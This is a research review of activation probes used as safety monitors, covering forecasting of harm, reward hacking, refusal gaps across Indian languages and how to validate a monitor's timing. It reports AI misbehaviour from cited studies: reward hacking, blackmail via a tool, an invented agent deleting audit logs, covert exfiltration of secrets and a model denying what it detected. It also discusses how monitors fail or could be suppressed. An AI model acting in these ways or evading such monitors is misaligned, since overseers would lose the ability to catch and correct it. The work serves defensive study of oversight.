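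On new prompts, the probes identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91 per cent of the time, and more than 70 per cent of the time in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Probes trained only on finished answers forecast much worse, especially early in the reasoning. A designer who wants forecasts therefore cannot simply apply a probe that detects a behaviour in finished text at an earlier point.

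Kortukov and colleagues compared the probes only with random guesses and the dataset average. Their steering experiment is better evidence that the probes respond to more than the prompt. At each step, the model wrote several candidate sentences, and a small neural-network probe selected the one with the highest or lowest forecast. In R1-Llama-8B, steering in one direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 70 to 90 per cent, and steering in the other lowered it to 29 per cent. All the candidates follow the same prompt, so a probe that detected only the topic would have scored them equally. But the candidates differ in wording, and a text classifier might have ranked them just as well.

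When a signal appears can depend on the model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring rule instead of doing the task. The researchers fine-tuned three models on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples, and tracked a probe's score through up to 512 tokens of reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was high early and then declined. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose towards the end. In Falcon3-7B, it rose late when 5 or 10 per cent of the training examples were hacks, and was more even when the share was larger. These patterns held for reasoning of different lengths.

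Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that monitors can often detect reward hacking well before the final answer. But they trained their probe to distinguish a model fine-tuned entirely on hacks from one fine-tuned on none. Every token from the first model counted as a positive example, including tokens where it was doing nothing wrong. A high early score may therefore reflect the model's general tendency to hack rather than whether it will hack this time. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* supports this interpretation. In agents built from similarly fine-tuned models, high reward-hack activation did not necessarily precede an exploit, and adding the decision's context and the model's uncertainty about its next output improved the forecast.

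### Where forecasts failed

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether three methods could forecast a model's actions before it took them.

A monitor for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used a direction that separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. Its score did not cross the alarm threshold in any of 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or in any of 342 cases where the model was given the start of an unsafe reply and continued it. A different threshold might have caught some of these cases, but the lack of alarms could not have been predicted from the perfect AUROC. Wilhelm and colleagues' probe also learned to separate two versions of a model, so it needs a similar test.

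Fomin and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of partial unsafe replies. The activations predicted the prompt's domain with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above the majority baseline. Training on one domain and testing on another brought no gain in five of six pairings. If unsafe behaviour was more common in some domains than in others, the probe could have reached 0.801 partly by recognising the domain. The failure to transfer fits that explanation.

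Researchers tested directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, using a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The projections onto these directions made sense, but steering with them looked less specific once the researchers also tried directions for unrelated subjects such as cats and weather. They also compared two versions of the scenario that began with the same text, and the activations were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed.

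That last result follows from causal attention, so it would hold for any probe. Before an agent opens the email that will lead it to blackmail, a reading can reflect at most how the agent is disposed to respond to such an email.

Probes on programming agents have had the same difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took readings after one, three, five and ten turns from two models that had each attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. Linear probes identified the software repository almost perfectly. Among attempts at the same task, their average AUROC for predicting failure was 0.513 in one model and 0.509 in the other. The first model's sample was large enough to rule out values above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

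*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a much better result, an AUROC of 0.989 for predicting three steps ahead that a Qwen2.5-7B agent would fail at a simulated household task. The signal remained after a correction for the step number. However, probes also identified the task from the activations with 83 per cent balanced accuracy, so it would help to know how well the forecast separates successful from failed attempts at the same task.

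### What a claim about the future requires

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, sets out five requirements for the claim that a model's activations contain information about a possible future:

1. The researcher defines the future state or event precisely.
2. The reading comes before the output, at a stated place.
3. The signal changes when the researcher changes the alternatives.
4. Controls rule out that the probe reconstructs the answer from the prompt, the model's choice or the options it has to choose between.
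5. The probe passes tests on known cases and new data, with a large enough sample.

Meeting all five would still not show that the model was, at that moment, working out what it would do later, or that it causally used the information.

Sion's own experiments show how easily a probe can appear to predict the future. Gemma-4-31B chose between two routes through a small network described in the prompt, and a probe tried to identify a state on the route the model did not choose. Sion had to drop the original target because in all 300 pilot cases it was the state with the lowest reward in the prompt. With a new target, the probe was right about both members of the pair in 2.0 per cent of 293 matched pairs. A baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice was right about both in 19.5 per cent.

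An improved probe reached 69 per cent on the development data. But there were only two states at the relevant depth, one on each route, so knowing the chosen state was enough to identify the other. A control that used this process of elimination reached 82 per cent.

Sion then built pairs in which the unchosen route changed while the model's choice and the activations for the candidate answers stayed the same. The probe was right 52 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The same method was right 76 per cent of the time when identifying how the chosen route continued, so the chance result was not simply due to a broken probe.

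A safety monitor still needs to be tested with changed alternatives and controls against reconstruction, even though it does not have to show that a model imagines its future actions. A monitor that relies on the topic will fail when the topic stops predicting the behaviour. Matched prompts on the same topic with opposite outcomes would test for this, as would repeated runs of one prompt.

### Ranking prompts and ranking runs

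Most of the positive and negative results are compatible because they concern different claims. SingProbe's test on safe beginnings and ForeSight both support the claim that early readings can rank prompts by how likely they are to lead to harm. Fomin and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a reading must predict a particular act and keep working in new settings. The best evidence that probes can distinguish runs of the same prompt comes from Kortukov and colleagues' steering, where the model had already written different sentences in each run.

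The studies are more directly comparable on transfer to new data, where their results differ less than their headline claims do. Wang and colleagues trained ForeSight on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other four. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1 was between 42 and 59, depending on the training set, while a coin toss would score a little under 50. Transfer was better for Qwen3-8B, at 59 to 72, but those tests contain few harmful replies. ForeSight did better than the other trained detectors in this comparison, but its Llama results are not far from the failed transfer that Fomin and colleagues report.

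Ranking prompts is enough for choosing which conversations get a slower, more compute-intensive check, but deciding whether to stop a run requires more information about that run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts at programming tasks under a fixed token budget to estimate how accurate a monitor that stops runs must be. In one set of tasks, stopping unpromising runs after five turns increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor's AUROC within tasks was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Existing early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. A safety monitor could require less accuracy, because allowing a serious attack may do far more harm than interrupting a harmless run.

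## Can a monitor read something the model still holds but no longer acts on?

Suppose an agent is told to tidy a server. It considers deleting the audit logs, decides against it and goes back to tidying. Fifty tokens later, a probe for harmful intent still gives a high score. The agent may be about to delete the logs after all, or it may have dropped the plan while its activations still encode it. A monitor should stop the agent only in the first case.

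### Four states of decodable information

Information that a probe can decode may be in any of four states, which differ in what the information does to the output.

| State | Affected earlier tokens | Affects the next token | Can affect later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | No | No | No |
| Leftover | Yes | No | No |
| Waiting | Either | No | Yes |
| Active | Either | Yes | Either |

The dropped plan is leftover if none of the agent's later actions depend on it. It is waiting if the model might retrieve it through the key–value cache at a later token, for example when the disk fills up again.

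A probe's score cannot fill in any of these columns. The score depends only on the reading and the probe's own weights, while the effect of the information depends on everything the model computes afterwards. Let y be the model's preference for some output, such as the word "delete", and let ŵ be the probe's direction scaled to length one. A small push of size ε along that direction changes y by about

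change in y ≈ ε × (∇y · ŵ),

where ∇y is the gradient of y with respect to the reading. The gradient depends on the later layers, which the probe does not see. Two models could have identical activations up to layer 20 and differ only above it. A layer-20 probe would give both the same score, even if only one of them acted on the information.

Waiting information is even harder, because y then belongs to a token that does not exist yet. Whether a dropped plan is leftover or waiting can depend on what the user types next.

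A probe can predict a model's future output even when the model has no plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no planning.

Causal attention also prevents later tokens from changing the activations at earlier positions, so information that a probe can read at one position stays readable there. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examines dialogues in which a user revises an earlier detail. After the revision, probes could still read the old value at its original mention with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90 across models. Testing whether the model still carries the old value forward requires a reading at a later token.

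### Information that seems to have no effect

Researchers can test for unused information most cleanly in a small model whose task is fully known. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets. After the opening brackets "([{", for example, the model must close the curly bracket first, so it must find the most recent bracket still open, called the top of the stack. Two other quantities also describe the nesting. Depth is the number of open brackets, and distance is how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure.

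All three can be decoded, but the model depends on them to very different degrees. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task, even though the probe's estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Removing a few distance directions also had almost no effect. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's attention to the top of the stack, accuracy on widely separated brackets fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random attention link.

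The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers read depth and distance with probes, but read the top of the stack from the attention weights, which are part of the mechanism that retrieves it. The model may also use depth and distance. Further edits to the attention queries and keys showed that the depth and distance directions help determine where the second layer attends. The probes read the stream at the end of the network, where removing information comes too late to affect that attention step. The information may therefore have been used in one layer and remained readable afterward.

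Many directions that can be read from a language model's activations fail to change its behaviour when researchers add them to those activations. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated settled gains and losses from unsettled ones. They added it at five strengths, and the median change in the model's bets was zero each time. The same edit only slightly changed the model's answers on a simpler task, labelling each scenario as settled or not, so it may have been a weak way to change behaviour.

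Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters through training. Probes for the target variable reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 by step 1,000, but the AUROC computed from the largest model's own answer scores started at 0.524, close to chance. A model that cannot yet do the task can hardly be using the information well, so these early checkpoints are good evidence that readable information can go unused. Steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

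A failed edit does not prove that information is unused, because the researcher may have edited the wrong part of it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe on the last 12 tokens of an agent's reasoning predicted how settled its choice of action was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the length of the reasoning alone. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more than a random direction did. But when the researchers replaced the entire 12-token state with the state from another run, the agent switched to the other run's action in 20.8 per cent of cases. The activations at those tokens therefore affected the choice, even though the added direction did not control it.

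Some directions that a probe can read also control behaviour. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a model began to reason, probes could predict whether it would call a tool. Steering with a direction from the same position changed the decision, while steering with a direction from an unrelated task changed no decisions.

A single probe can also combine information the model acts on with information it holds but doesn't act on. Tiwari and colleagues found many features that moved their truth probe more than the model's answers. But removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the model was using the direction as a whole. Removing only the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped 6.8 per cent, but this rose to 17.6 per cent when the 16 features were chosen by how strongly they were active as well as by alignment.

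In one test on 800 statements, removing the features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the flips did not make the model more honest. The features seem to have pushed the model towards answering "True", which is a narrower causal role than the label "truth" suggests.

### Harm without refusal in Sarvam-30B

Sarvam-30B is an open reasoning model for English and the main Indian languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) investigates why such a model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in another language. The model might fail to recognise the harm, or recognise it and answer anyway.

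They matched 100 harmful prompts with harmless ones and used them in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Using differences of means, they computed a harm direction for each language and layer from readings at the prompt, and a refusal direction from readings at the point where the model gives its verdict.

The model's middle layers represent harm in much the same way in all six languages. At layer 11 (of 19, numbered 0 to 18), the English harm direction had a cosine of about 0.90 with those of the Indian languages, which had cosines of about 0.95 with one another. The accuracy of a probe that identified the language fell from 99.6 per cent at layer 1 to 40 per cent at layer 11.

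The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. Their cosine was at most 0.10 at any layer, although it reached 0.15 in individual languages. The change that accompanied refusal also arose late, with its length growing from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmfulness and refusal are separate in other models.

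The low cosine alone is weak evidence that the model does not use its harm signal to refuse. The two directions come from different tokens, and directions for the same property can differ between tokens, as Llorente-Saguer's two harmfulness directions did. A network can also turn a signal along one direction into a signal along another. Steering tests more directly whether the model uses its harm signal to refuse.

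#### One push or many

Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the model. They then applied the model's output matrix at each later layer, a method called the logit lens, to estimate how likely a refusal word was there. Adding the direction raised the refusal word's log-probability by 1.70 at layer 10, 1.62 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14, but lowered it by 1.31 at the output.

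With the same direction added at every generated token, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful prompts it had previously answered (confidence interval 50 to 78 per cent) and 4 per cent of harmless ones. A random direction of equal size produced refusals on about 13 per cent of the harmful prompts. The researchers conclude that the model builds up its refusal as it generates text, rather than deriving it from the harm signal in one pass.

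That is plausible, but the two tests measure different outcomes. One measures the probability of a refusal word as the next token, which was about e⁻³⁸ at the output even without the edit. The other counts refusals in finished replies. A single edit also changes the keys and values that later tokens can attend to, and the logit lens at the edited position cannot detect any effect this has on those tokens.

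Steering at every token also changes the reasoning the model writes, and Yang and colleagues showed in R1-Llama-8B that such text can carry a steering effect forward. Some of the effect in Sarvam-30B may therefore come from the written reasoning rather than from a harm signal that persists in the activations.

The edit's effect also depended on the layer. With the same strength at every step, it restored refusal in 87 per cent of cases at layer 5, 93 per cent at layer 8, 80 per cent at layer 10, 47 per cent at layer 12 and 29 per cent at layer 14. These figures are rough, since the main test also used layer 10 but gave 65 per cent. Kompella and Mahajan interpret the drop after layers 11 to 12 as a sign that the model's decision is settled there. Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation, because activations usually grow with depth, which makes an edit of fixed size relatively weaker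 in later layers.

The refusal direction cleanly separates refusals from compliance at the output, but adding it produced at most one refusal in five attempts. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

#### A signal the model outweighs

Another edit suggests that the harm signal still had some effect in the prompts the model answered. Two methods of attributing the output to parts of the network identified a feed-forward block in layer 18 that pushed towards refusal and an attention block in the same layer that pushed against it. Halving the attention block's output made the model refuse 54 per cent of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and one of 35 harmless prompts. In many of those harmful prompts, a push towards refusal was apparently already present but too weak to make the model refuse. Information can change the probabilities of the next token without changing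 which token the model writes.

The strength of the harm signal may matter as well. At layer 11, the average difference between harmful and harmless readings had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. Prompts in different languages also pass through different parts of the network in later layers. At each layer, Sarvam-30B passes each token through a few of 128 small networks called experts. Of the ten experts most closely associated with harm, English shared five to seven with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18. Two prompts with the same harm score in the middle of the network may therefore go through different computations before the model replies.

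The claims about generation rest on this one reasoning model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a similar pair of late components, one for refusal and one against it, but the researchers tested that model without reasoning. A language model judged the refusals. It agreed with a keyword rule in 38 of 39 sampled cases, but no large human check supports the labels. Every edit in the study aimed to increase refusal. To show that the model normally relies on the harm direction, researchers would need to remove that direction on prompts the model refuses and see whether the model then complies.

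A model can also hold an ordinary fact without using it. In *When Context Changes* (2026), Qwen and Llama sometimes answered with an outdated value after the conversation had supplied a new one. In those cases, a last-layer probe at the answer position still gave the current value an average probability of 85 per cent in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama, compared with 3 to 6 per cent with randomly reassigned labels.

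### Information that waits in the cache

A model processes a story before it reaches the question, so it has to store information that it may not need. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model can store information at one token together with an address. A later token forms a matching pointer, and attention uses the match to fetch the information. A probe at the storage token gives the same score whether or not the question follows.

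An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that earlier activations can affect a much later answer. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. If the researchers added the concept of the inserted word to the activations on the original sentence, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. Adding the concept after the inserted word did not have this effect.

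The timing control makes this good evidence that the model uses activations from before the inserted word. But the researchers planted the concept, so the result doesn't show that a plan the model formed itself would persist in the same way.

In another experiment, Opus 4.1 was told to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept was readable in the middle layers but faded to baseline by the last layer. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still above baseline at the last layer. A monitor on a middle layer of Opus 4.1 would therefore detect a concept that has little or no effect on the token being written, while a monitor on the last layer would miss it. The concept might still affect later tokens, but the experiment did not test that.

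A monitor can give a low score while the model still holds the information. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the emotion relevant to the current phrase. When a text mentioned a person again, even with a pronoun, the emotion associated with that person reappeared in the later layers. Between those mentions, a monitor reading the current token could have given a low score.

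The researchers also tried to train a probe for a character's lasting emotional state. It identified hidden emotions correctly in 76 per cent of test cases, with 15 emotions to choose from. But on ordinary documents, it gave its highest scores to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may store any lasting state in the keys and values, where attention can retrieve it when needed.

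Information that the model should no longer use can also still affect its answer. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested models on texts that state a fact, such as the day of a meeting, and then correct it. The old value still biased the models' answers. In six of nine models, blocking attention from the answer to the old statement left this bias unchanged, but blocking attention from every later token to the old statement removed it. The old value had reached the answer through the tokens in between, including the correction. In the other three models, much of the bias came from the answer attending directly to the old statement.

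A monitor therefore can't treat an earlier plan as finished just because the text contains a correction or a change of mind. But the old value in these tests was a stated fact, and a model may handle a rejected plan differently.

### What happens as time passes

Researchers have to follow the information from token to token to find out whether a dropped plan stays readable. Mendi and Bent (2026) did this in *Why2Speak* with Qwen3-8B, which reads a group conversation and reasons before deciding whether to speak or stay silent. The model should speak in five types of situation, such as when a false claim needs correcting or a term needs defining.

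Before the reasoning, a probe identified the type of situation with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, compared with 0.20 for chance and about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 0.335, barely above the shuffled-label probes. By contrast, the AUROC for predicting the decision was 0.664 before the reasoning, close to the 0.631 of a classifier that read only the text. It was still between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and rose to 0.976 at the end.

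Mendi and Bent interpret this as the model first representing what kind of situation it faces and then converting that into a decision. They fitted a separate probe at each position, so the fall in type accuracy is not merely the result of using a probe at a position it wasn't trained on. But they did not test whether the model used the type information, which might have faded because it was not being used. That information also remains in the activations of the prompt tokens, which the model can attend to from later positions. The rise in the decision signal is also hard to interpret, because the model may already have written its conclusion by the end of the reasoning.

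A signal can also rise because the model is about to write a particular word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using reasoning problems with several candidate answers. Qwen3.5-4B often names a wrong candidate before it reaches the right one. Just before the first such mention, a probe identified the candidate the model was about to name with 0.966 accuracy. Another probe on the same activations identified the final answer with 0.221 accuracy, where chance was 0.186.

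Han and colleagues also measured how accurately the final answer could be read around its first mention in the conclusion. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the mention, 0.393 four tokens before, 0.857 one token before and 0.389 two tokens after. The signal fell by more than half within three tokens but stayed above chance. The remaining signal may not be left over from an answer the model had finished using, because the model still had to write its final answer line.

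The pattern reversed in Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, where a probe that could read all the reasoning so far decoded the final answer more easily than the next candidate to be named. The model, the task and the probe all changed together, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. The first result still suggests a test for a safety probe that scores high just before the words "delete the logs". Because the model may be about to write "I should not delete the logs", the test would compare the score before such sentences with the score before real commands.

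The table shows why these studies cannot answer the question about dropped plans on their own.

| Study | Time within a generation | Other comparisons | Edits to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kompella and Mahajan | One step against every step | Layers, directions and components | Yes |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Fixed at the last prompt token | Sets of features at one layer | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Not varied | Layers, directions and attention links | Yes |
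| Mendi and Bent | Before, during and after the reasoning | Layers | No |
| Han and colleagues | Tokens before and after a mention | Layers | Attempted, but failed a validity check |

Xun's experiment also covers a span of time, but the span is the model's training, not a conversation.

Other researchers have varied when an edit is applied without also tracking a probe. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening one feature for a single step made Llama-3.1-8B start reasoning through mathematics problems. The effect dropped sharply if the edit came after the first generated token. Some of the direct answers were only about three tokens long, so a late edit sometimes had little left to change.

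*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares steering directions taken from different tokens. Activations from just before a behaviour gave stronger directions than activations from text that already showed it. Signs of a behaviour may therefore be easy to read after it has appeared, while the activations most useful for producing it come earlier. The comparison does not show that the later activations once influenced the behaviour and then stopped doing so.

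None of these studies directly shows that an intention stays readable after it stops affecting behaviour. Direct evidence would need to show, in the same runs, that editing the intention at an early token changes behaviour, that the same edit at a later token does not, and that a probe can still decode the intention at that later token. The refusal cliff is not direct evidence, because its high plateau may reflect harmfulness rather than an intention to refuse. The work on corrected facts comes closest, but the old information still affected behaviour in that work.

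### Which monitors this hurts and which it helps

Information that a model holds but doesn't act on may be the most valuable kind for a monitor that classifies requests. If a model internally represents a request as harmful but complies anyway, the monitor may be the only remaining safeguard. An obvious use is screening requests in languages where a model refuses less reliably. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 28 per cent of harmful prompts in the Indian languages, compared with 7 per cent in English. Zhao and colleagues' jailbreak detector uses the same kind of mismatch between a model's internal representation of harm and its response.

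Activations can also contain information that a model's text denies. In *Latent Introspection*, researchers planted concepts in the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anyone had done so, but the logit lens revealed signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt explained how such detection could work, the model's sensitivity to planted concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A change of prompt can therefore make a model act on information that previously had little effect on its output, which is a reason for monitors to look for such information.

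Relying on a signal that does not affect the model's behaviour is risky because further training could move or erase it without visibly changing the output. Attackers might also suppress the signal without making the model less useful to them. The designer therefore has to retest the probe after each update, even if the model's behaviour looks the same.

Probes that read information the model no longer acts on are least reliable for forecasting its behaviour. In Sarvam-30B, a harm probe would give high scores to many requests that the model goes on to answer, so it would predict refusals poorly. Using such a probe to explain or steer the model's behaviour is risky for the same reason.

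Leftover plans are a particular problem for monitors that stop an agent. If agents considered a harmful action in 100 runs and went through with it in five, a probe whose score stayed high after every rejected plan would be wrong in 95 of its 100 alarms. That error rate might be acceptable if an alarm only sends the run to a reviewer, who may want to know that the agent considered the action, but it would be too high for shutting the agent down automatically.

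A monitor can make better use of information the model holds but no longer acts on by combining it with a prediction of whether the model will refuse. A high harm score at the end of the request and a low predicted chance of refusal just before the answer together identify requests that the model represents as harmful but is likely to answer.

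## How could the timing of a monitor be validated?

A high score in the middle of a reply can be a forecast, a sign that the model has already committed itself, or a trace of a plan it has dropped. To tell these apart, a tester has to find out how the model would continue from that point, and a probe's accuracy on finished replies doesn't reveal that. A full test of a monitor's timing would have seven steps:

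1. State the monitor's job: to classify the request, judge the reply so far, or forecast behaviour.
2. Choose the token position, layer and pooling rule on data kept apart from the final test.
3. Check that surface cues, such as the last word of the prompt, do not explain the score.
4. Stop the reply after t tokens, sample many continuations, and record r(t), the share that end in the behaviour. Repeat this for a series of values of t.
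5. Compare r(t) with the probe's score p(t) at the same tokens.
6. Alter the information at that token and layer, resample, and see whether r(t) changes.
7. Fix a threshold, run the monitor on new conversations, and count false alarms, misses and lead times.

A monitor that only classifies requests can skip steps 4 to 6, because the right answer doesn't depend on what the model does next.

### A worked example

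The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks an agent to tidy a server. In the first run, the agent deletes the audit logs, and the first harmful token is token 70 of its reply. A tester samples 100 continuations from each of three points and finds that r(t) is 0.30 at the start of the reply, 0.35 at token 20 and 0.90 at token 40. The monitor fires at token 45.

The lead time is 70 − 45 = 25 tokens, which is enough to block the command if the server reacts that quickly. But the alert comes after the commitment point, which lies between tokens 20 and 40. The rise from 0.30 to 0.35 is within sampling error, since each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, but the jump to 0.90 is far outside it. By token 45, the monitor may be responding to something the agent has already written, such as a remark that the logs take up too much space, and a text classifier might have flagged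 that too.

Firing at token 20 would not have been better. The lead time would have been 50 tokens, but 65 of the 100 continuations from there were harmless. The ideal score at token 20 is 0.35, because no probe could have known that r(t) was about to rise. If each possible next token w has probability P(w), then

r(t) = Σ P(w) × r(t+1 after w),

so the average of r over the possible next tokens equals its present value. The model picks the next token at random after the reading, so the reading cannot reveal which way r(t) will move. A test that uses only harmful replies hides this, because it keeps mostly the runs in which r(t) rose. An overconfident monitor then appears to have a long lead time.

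In a second run, the agent considers deleting the logs and then goes back to tidying. The probe's score stays at 0.90, but r(t) has fallen to 0.02 by token 60, so the score is a poor forecast at that token. A monitor that stopped the agent there would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. The 0.02 is uncertain because it comes from only two harmful continuations out of 100, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. A grader that mislabels 2 per cent of harmless continuations would also produce the same figure.

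In the second run, the probe may be responding to the words "audit logs", which are still in the context, so the result doesn't prove that the agent still holds the plan it dropped. The information could also have an effect that the run missed, because the continuations leave out later events that could revive the plan, such as a message that the disk is full again.

Removing the information and resampling would help little here, since r(t) is already close to zero. Detecting a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 would take about 2,300 continuations each with and without the edit. A better test is to add the message about the full disk to both versions and check whether the edit changes how often the agent deletes the logs.

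### Checking the reading and ruling out surface cues

A tester first has to check that the recorded vector is the intended one. Sion recomputed the model's output scores from the captured activations and required the score for every token in the vocabulary to be within 0.25 of the original. Some software returns the last layer's activations only after a final rescaling, so an experimenter can easily read one quantity and edit another.

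As a simple example of step 2, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation to choose the layer and the template token together. It trains on four-fifths of the training data and scores on the remaining fifth, holding out each fifth in turn. The winning combination still needs to be evaluated on a separate test set.

An experiment in *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a surface cue can produce a perfect score. The researchers built a monitor for agents that smuggle out secrets in encoded form. They ran 20 malicious and 20 harmless prompts through Qwen-7B and trained a separate probe on the last input token's activations at the embedding layer and at each of the 28 layers above it. Every probe, including the one at the embedding layer, had an AUROC of 1.000.

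The result at the embedding layer was suspicious because the vector there depends only on the token itself. The malicious prompts ended in 13 different tokens and the harmless ones in five others, so a probe could succeed just by learning each group's final tokens. Revankar and colleagues then made the two groups of prompts more alike. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Prompts | Embedding layer | Layer 1 | Layer 14 | Layer 28 |
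|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Same block of credentials in both groups | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Same closing sentence in both groups | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Both changes | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| Original, with shuffled labels | 0.487 | 0.512 | 0.412 | 0.537 |

When all prompts end with the same sentence, they have the same vector at the embedding layer, so performance there must be at chance. Shuffling the labels tests whether the training method produces high scores even when there is nothing to learn.

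Matching the last token removes only that token as a cue. From layer 1 upward, attention can bring in any other difference between the prompts, including what they ask for. Revankar and colleagues interpret the remaining signal as the choice between encoding text directly and having a tool do it. But both groups of prompts in this test routed work to tools, so the probes may only be separating malicious requests from harmless ones. Probes that read a template token pass the last-token control automatically but still need the other controls, including the matched pairs and text baselines that forecasts require.

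The labels can also leak into the probe's other inputs. Sion's probe compares the activations with a vector for each possible answer, and those vectors could contain clues about which answer is right.

### Estimating r(t)

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's answers token by token and found single tokens after which one final answer suddenly became highly likely. Yamaguchi and colleagues later resampled sentence by sentence to find when refusals become fixed.

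Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much resampling is enough. They took a model's most likely answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions. At each position in the answer, they sampled up to 200 continuations for every next token with a probability of at least 5 per cent, and weighted the final answers by that token's probability. To validate a monitor, a tester should instead start from replies the deployed system wrote and use that system's sampling settings, because r(t) depends on both.

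The sampling error of r(t) with S continuations is

standard error = √(r(t) × (1 − r(t)) / S).

At r(t) = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with eight continuations, 0.16 with ten and 0.05 with 100. Bigelow and colleagues found that the noise in their estimates shrank almost exactly as this formula predicts. With hundreds of continuations, the curves were smooth apart from a few sharp jumps. Many of the jumps in a curve based on ten continuations are therefore probably noise. The eight continuations per point that Ant Group used, or the ten that Kortukov and colleagues used, are enough to find a trend over many replies but too few to locate the commitment point in a single reply.

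Sampling fewer positions saves compute but can miss the jump. With 30 smoothed samples per position, the average error near jumps rose from 0.067 when Bigelow and colleagues sampled every fourth token to 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. At wider spacings the error levelled off, because the method had in effect missed the jump. (The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and reference shares of each answer.)

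The smoothing method looks for jumps and pools samples from neighbouring positions between those jumps. With 30 samples at every fourth token, it did about as well as raw data with 3.3 times as many samples. But for the largest jumps it was slightly worse than the raw data, and its 90 per cent intervals contained the reference value only 48 to 64 per cent of the time. Someone looking for a commitment point could first sample at widely spaced tokens, then at every token around the jump.

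The main weakness of resampling is the amount of computation it takes. Bigelow and colleagues generated 1.77 billion tokens to study 100 questions in two models with 8 billion parameters. Resampling agents is harder still, because every continuation may call tools, and the tester has to restore files and accounts to their state at token t. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes running dozens to hundreds of new runs per query as prohibitive in deployment. It resamples once to label training data, then trains a forecaster that needs only a single run.

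### Comparing the score with r(t)

A probe's raw score may not be a probability, so the tester can use separate data to convert it to one, then average (p(t) − r(t))² over tokens and replies. Simple baselines should include a constant, the average rate for each prompt, and the token's position, since r(t) tends to move towards 0 or 1 as a reply goes on. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) guards against position effects in its probe, which predicts whether a model has settled on a final answer. The probe pools only the most recent sentences, because pooling over the whole text would mix early and late steps.

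A probe trained on resampled rates may still estimate them poorly. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a probe on these rates at each step of a chain of reasoning. In every training run, the probe's average error was larger than the error from always predicting zero. Predicting zero is hard to beat if most rates are near zero, but a probe that does worse is not useful for estimating r(t).

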